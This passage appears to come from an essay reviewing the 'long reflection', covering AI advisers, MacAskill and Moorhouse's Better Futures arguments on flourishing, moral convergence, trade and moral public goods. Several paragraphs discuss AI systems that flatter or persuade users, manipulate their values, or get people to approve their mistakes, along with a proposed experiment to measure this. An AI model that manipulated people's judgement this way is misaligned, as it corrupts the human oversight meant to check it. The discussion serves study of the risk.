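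*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes AI agents that act as stewards of a person's values. A steward would keep a structured record of what she cares about in the long run, separate from her passing preferences, and would act on it when she dealt with companies or other AI systems. If she valued honest friendship, it might warn her that a companion app was flattering her to keep her talking. The paper does not test a steward against a system trying to persuade the steward's owner.

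A steward would also have to decide which changes of mind to resist. If the person it serves comes to care about insects after a long conversation with an AI, that might be moral growth or successful manipulation. A steward that resisted every change would also protect her prejudices. This is Dai's problem of defence, and in his exchange with Shah he named two technical approaches as the most promising. One is to solve metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and the other is to have an AI work from what idealised humans would think, so that it could later undo the damage. He also hoped that someone might find a way round the problem with corrigible AI.

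Some protection is possible without solving it. Developers could stop rewarding AI for changing users' minds or pleasing them. People could consult several systems from competing companies and have them criticise each other, although models that learned from the same text may make the same mistakes. *AI for Civilizational Sanity (2026)* discusses reliability tracking, which could keep a public record of how often an AI adviser turned out to be right. The record would cover only claims that later events can prove right or wrong, and an adviser might earn trust on those and misuse it on others.

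### Adviser or main thinker

The evidence on AI as an adviser is fairly encouraging. AI can correct false beliefs, help groups find common ground and do technical work whose results people can check. These benefits depend on the system's aims, since an AI that tries to please or persuade may leave people worse off than having no AI.

The evidence for AI as the main thinker is much weaker. AI's best results come from mathematics, where a computer can check each proof, and no experiment has shown comparable reliability on questions of value. Human approval does not establish that reliability if AI can get people to approve its mistakes.

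Suppose an AI reaches the right conclusion 70% of the time, and people accept 90% of its right conclusions and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 87.5% of the conclusions they accept are right, so human judgement has improved on the AI's 70%. If the AI argues so well that people accept 85% of its wrong conclusions, only about 71% of what they accept is right, and their judgement has added almost nothing.

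A long reflection makes this worse because later conclusions rest on earlier ones. If ten conclusions in a row must be right and their chances are independent, the careful users get all ten right about 26% of the time and the persuaded users about 3%.

Researchers could use current models to measure how well people resist wrong conclusions. They would choose hard questions whose answers experts know but participants don't, and randomly assign the AI to argue for the right answer or a wrong one. If participants mostly believed whatever the AI argued, their approval would be worthless as a check, and AI should not do most of the thinking. If they accepted the right answers and rejected the wrong ones, people could let AI do much more of the work and audit a sample of it.

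The test would have to use questions about facts, logic or law, because nobody has an answer key for ethics. Researchers could partly make up for this by having AI systems argue opposite sides of a moral question to different groups, then checking whether the groups reached roughly the same conclusion. If they did, people would be doing some of their own thinking, though they might all share the same mistake. If each group sided with its own AI, the AI would in effect be making the decision. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, since people who can resist today's systems may not be able to resist the next.

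## Whether reflection would lead to agreement and a good future

Even if AI gave honest advice and people judged it well, reflection would produce a good future only if people reached good views, agreed on them to some extent and acted on them. The original proposal left all this to a safe and thoughtful humanity. In 2018 MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one.

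In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) no longer relies on that hope. The series, which he published with Forethought, includes his essays on lock-in and on keeping options open, and two he wrote with Moorhouse on how hard a very good future is to reach and whether people would steer towards one.

### Survival and flourishing

The series starts from a simple model:

expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value achieved given survival

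"Surviving" here means getting through this century without an event that leaves the future almost worthless. A takeover by AI systems that create nothing of value counts as a failure to survive, even if some people live through it. MacAskill calls the other factor "flourishing" and measures it as a percentage of a best feasible future, the benchmark he also uses to define viatopia. His example uses numbers close to his own views.

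| | Chance of surviving | Value achieved | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Remove the whole risk of not surviving | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Make surviving futures slightly better | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Make surviving futures as good as possible | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Raising the value achieved from 10% to 12.5% does as much good as removing the risk entirely. Fully solving the problem of flourishing would add 72 percentage points, 36 times the 2 points gained by fully solving the problem of survival.

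In this model, flourishing is the larger problem whenever the chance of survival is higher than the share of possible value that survivors would achieve. Someone who expects survivors to achieve 10% of that value would have to put the risk of catastrophe above 90% to conclude that survival is the larger problem. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) accepts that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

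Ord's plan puts safety first and leaves the question of which future is best until later. That order makes sense if a safe humanity would probably go on to do very well, but MacAskill expects it to achieve a tenth or less of what it could achieve.

### Why the target may be narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a "common-sense utopia" might achieve only a small part of the possible value, because it could get important questions wrong without anyone noticing. In the utopia they describe, a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer.

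| Question | What a happy society might do | What it would lose on another moral view |
|---|---|---|
| How many people should there be? | Keep the population small | Most of the good lives that could have existed |
| What makes a life go well? | Create minds that feel constant bliss | Friendship, knowledge and achievement |
| What do we owe digital minds? | Let people own them like software | Much better lives for most of the beings in existence |
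| Should digital minds vote? | Give them full voting rights | Human values, once digital minds form the majority |
| What should happen to other star systems? | Leave them untouched | Flourishing lives on planets that stay barren |

People have often failed to see such mistakes. Even some victims of slavery and rigid social rank did not think these arrangements wrong. Today religious conservatives, socialists and environmentalists each think the world is going badly wrong, for different reasons.

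One serious mistake could be enough if the value of the future depends on many factors that multiply. A person with good health, money and friends may still have a poor life because of severe depression. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, points out that ten factors at 90% each leave only about 35% of the value. Larger mistakes leave much less:

| Score on every factor | Value left with 5 factors | Value left with 10 factors |
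|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine giving each future a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five independent factors. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average product of all five is only about 0.03. The best future in a thousand has a product of about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that.

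The result of this toy model depends heavily on its assumptions. If mistakes on different questions added up instead of compounding, a society that scored 90% on everything would keep 90% of the value. The factors also may not be independent. A society that reasons well about animals will probably reason well about digital minds too, which would make excellent futures more common than they are in the model, where scores are random.

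If the model is roughly right, it gives a strong reason to reflect. Improving all ten scores from 70% to 90% would multiply the value of the future by about twelve. Better ways of thinking might improve every score at once, which no single reform could do.

### How much depends on the theory of value

Critics can avoid this conclusion by holding a less demanding theory of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory "easygoing" if many futures come close to the best by its standards, and "fussy" if few do. They argue that most plausible theories are fussy.

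One reason is that people could eventually reach some 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. To come close to the full amount, people would also have to use nearly all the resources in those galaxies in something close to the best way.

Some theories put an upper limit on how much good the future can contain, but this doesn't always make them easy to satisfy. Suppose a theory counts good and bad things separately, and one happy solar system gets halfway to the limit on good. If the theory treats good and bad alike, one solar system full of suffering gets halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then lose half the possible value if just one of its solar systems contained that much suffering.

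A theory that adds good and bad together before applying the limit is less demanding, but it has strange results. If the good in one half of a universe exactly cancelled out the bad in the other, the universe would be worth nothing overall, and adding one happy solar system would make the whole future mostly great.

MacAskill's later work weakens the argument from size. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) presents an idea he is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. On this view, as MacAskill explains in his replies to comments, a life adds less value the more similar lives already exist. Filling billions of galaxies with copies of one ideal life would then add much less value than if every copy counted fully. But a future could still fall far short of the best by being too uniform.

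Many people would also be satisfied with a future that falls far short of the best. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who wants their own part of the world to go well and nothing repugnant to happen elsewhere. He thinks such views are harder to defend than they look, but "not totally doomed". For people with such views, the original plan may work well enough, since safety and freedom would provide most of what they want.

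Moorhouse adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be far better than today's world, with joy and discovery. These fractions are defined by gambles, so a future is worth half of the best if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Anyone who calls common-sense utopia a near failure must therefore think that the coin toss would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitively obvious. They also say that thinking a gamble is better doesn't mean that anyone should take it.

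### Why thinking longer may not bring agreement

People can deliberately bring about outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but planes are common because engineers set out to build them. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask whether most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and would want to bring it about. Many readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would probably do so, given good conditions for reflection.

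People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these help with almost any goal. That agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them and has to decide what to use them for. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Most people have done very little moral reflection, so their agreement today is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it. Small differences in how they reason could lead them to very different views over a long reflection.

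Past moral progress is encouraging, but much of it came from people who protested against their own treatment. Progress that relies on victims speaking up would miss some of the largest questions. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest. People who don't exist yet can't argue that they should be brought into existence, and designers could make digital minds that never complain.

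AI could let each person simulate millions of years of their own reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to remove many factual and logical errors, but people would still start from different views and trust different ways of reflecting. Some would reject the results. For example, a man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that endless reflection would stop him putting her interests above a stranger's, but he would probably buy it anyway. Politicians likewise choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it.

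Great wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves. But Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Giving makes up a much larger share of what billionaires actually spend, perhaps 20–50%, so the evidence is mixed. People could also want more for themselves without limit, for example if they wanted to own more galaxies than a rival.

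The paper's main argument is that reflection might not lead to agreement, whether or not morality is objective. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, people may find them so alien that they ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are none, it is hard to see why people who start with different values would end with the same ones. Even two people who both want to maximise happiness might disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best.

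This argument depends on a fussy theory of value, in which few futures are nearly as good as the best, so even small disagreements could lose most of the possible value. If many futures were nearly as good as the best, rough agreement would be enough, and people already have some of that.

### Trading between moral views

MacAskill once treated trade between people with different values as a fallback, but he and Moorhouse now think it offers the most realistic path to a very good future. Perhaps only a minority, possibly as few as one person in a million, would reach the right view and use their resources to act on it, but they could bargain with everyone else.

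Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Other groups could share the same place. For example, people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might create minds with plenty of both.

Trade works less well between views that each want unlimited resources for one specific purpose. If two groups want every galaxy for the worship of different gods, trade can at best double what each would have had alone.

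Threats could do far more damage. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless a person who does care pays. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out such threats. If good and bad count equally, the future loses only about two percentage points of its value. If harm counts a hundred times as much as good, the total is 0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone.

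Concentrated power could exclude the people who would find and act on the right view. If one person in a thousand would do so, a random group of 20 rulers would have about a 2% chance of including one, while a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include several. Majority rule could also shut out minorities by banning something that only they value highly.

People don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they may accept a fair bargaining procedure now that they would reject once they knew whom it favoured. This suggests settling some of the rules for bargaining before the reflection begins, whereas the original plan was to reflect first and decide afterwards.

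The arguments about convergence and trade made MacAskill more hopeful than he was in 2022. In *What We Owe the Future*, he estimated that if humanity survived, it would achieve less than 1% of the possible value on average. He raised the figure to nearly 10% after encountering some of these arguments, then lowered it slightly, to 5–10%, after analysing them in more depth.

### Paying for what everyone values a little

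In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor look at a kind of trade that could work even when everyone wants unlimited resources. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Owners value a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and don't value other people's simulations at all. Acting alone, each owner chooses simulations. But if all of them switch, there are a million galaxies of the shared good, which each owner values a thousand times as much as their own galaxy of simulations.

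If each owner values their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a shared goal, the deal works only with more than 1,000 owners. With 20, each would have to give up 1,000 units of value to gain 20, and would refuse. This is another reason to spread power widely. The deal doesn't require anyone to become very altruistic, since it is enough for the owners to care a little about the same thing.

In a fuller example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion and also need basic goods. If they coordinate, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good. Without coordination, they spend nothing on it and $96 trillion on their own simulations. A single ruler would spend all but $400 on simulations.

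Each owner would still prefer to keep their own simulations while the others switch. Contracts may not solve this, partly because people could alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good. Forethought thinks the most reliable method is a government that taxes everyone to fund what they vote for. That would need the kind of central power that Hanson distrusts, but fully independent communities would find it very hard to fund such goods.

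The post also considers cooperation with distant civilisations that nobody on Earth can contact. If their inhabitants reason as people here do, a person's decision to fund the shared good is evidence that those inhabitants will fund it too. Free riding would then make no sense, and even a dictator would have a reason to contribute. But this argument depends on a disputed theory of how to make decisions.

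The argument also requires some shared values. If people spent a fixed share of their income on shared goods regardless of price, coordination would not make them spend more. And if people agreed on something worthless or cruel, as they might, better coordination would produce more of it.

### Whether anyone can improve the odds

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to working on better futures is that the problem may be intractable. People may know that the future will probably fall far short of what it could be and still have no idea how to improve it. He replies that a decade ago AI safety also looked hopeless, until people worked on it.

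Commenters on MacAskill's launch post were less sure. Ben West argued that few measures reliably promote flourishing. For example, rights for digital minds might protect them from abuse but might also leave humans outnumbered and powerless. He thought preventing extinction was one of the safest bets. MacAskill agreed that any particular measure to promote flourishing might not be reliable.

He also argues that flourishing gets less attention than survival because people badly want to stay alive, so a high risk of extinction would require a major failure of rationality. Rohin Shah answered that such failures are normal, since people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, even though ageing kills most of them. If Shah is right, survival may be almost as neglected as flourishing.

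Another commenter in the discussion thread with Moorhouse preferred to make society reliably better step by step, even if it never reached the best future. The commenter pointed out that, by Moorhouse and MacAskill's account, people who aim at that narrow target will probably miss it too. This objection is strongest against detailed plans for an ideal world and weaker against viatopia, which is already close to what the commenter wanted.

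### What follows for the revisions

The revisions do well or badly depending on how far views would converge.

| Revision | If views converge | If they partly converge | If they do not converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the reflection | AI helps people find a shared answer sooner | AI mainly helps groups bargain | Faster thinking may sharpen disagreements |
| Keep options open | Later people will choose better | Later people can trade, if rules prevent threats | Waiting mostly postpones a fight over shares |
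| Aim for a society on track | Free discussion does most of the work | Society needs fair bargaining and shared funding | No society is on track by everyone's standards |
| Delay superintelligence | Extra time improves people's values | Extra time allows people to build institutions | Extra time helps mainly with safety |
| Drop the idea | People lose the most | People lose gains from cooperation | People lose little |

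A fast reflection poses a particular danger if views only partly converge, because people would learn exactly what they wanted before they had agreed on how to share resources. They would then be better at bargaining but less willing to accept terms that didn't favour them.

A delay that ends only when people agree has the reverse problem, since they may never agree. It would be better to end it once people have accepted rules for living with their disagreements. In the same thread, one commenter wanted to pause AI immediately and use the time to improve its philosophical ability and spread concern about better futures. The reply was that a pause starting in about two years might be ten times as useful for this work, because AI could then do much of it. That assumes AI would be good at philosophy by then, which Dai doubts.

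Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend acting mostly as if people's views could converge. If nobody's views converged, the best strategy might be to gain personal power, but someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still control only a ten-millionth. If views converge widely, the future is worth far more and the same effort could do more good. This argument is about where effort would be most useful, and it doesn't make convergence any more likely.

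They also doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another while AI systems would not. Shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to one specific set of values. If humans would converge because of something outside those preferences, such as the strength of the arguments, AI systems may converge on the same values. In that case, a mistake about who governs the future would do less damage, provided that whoever governs keeps reflecting and cares about the result.
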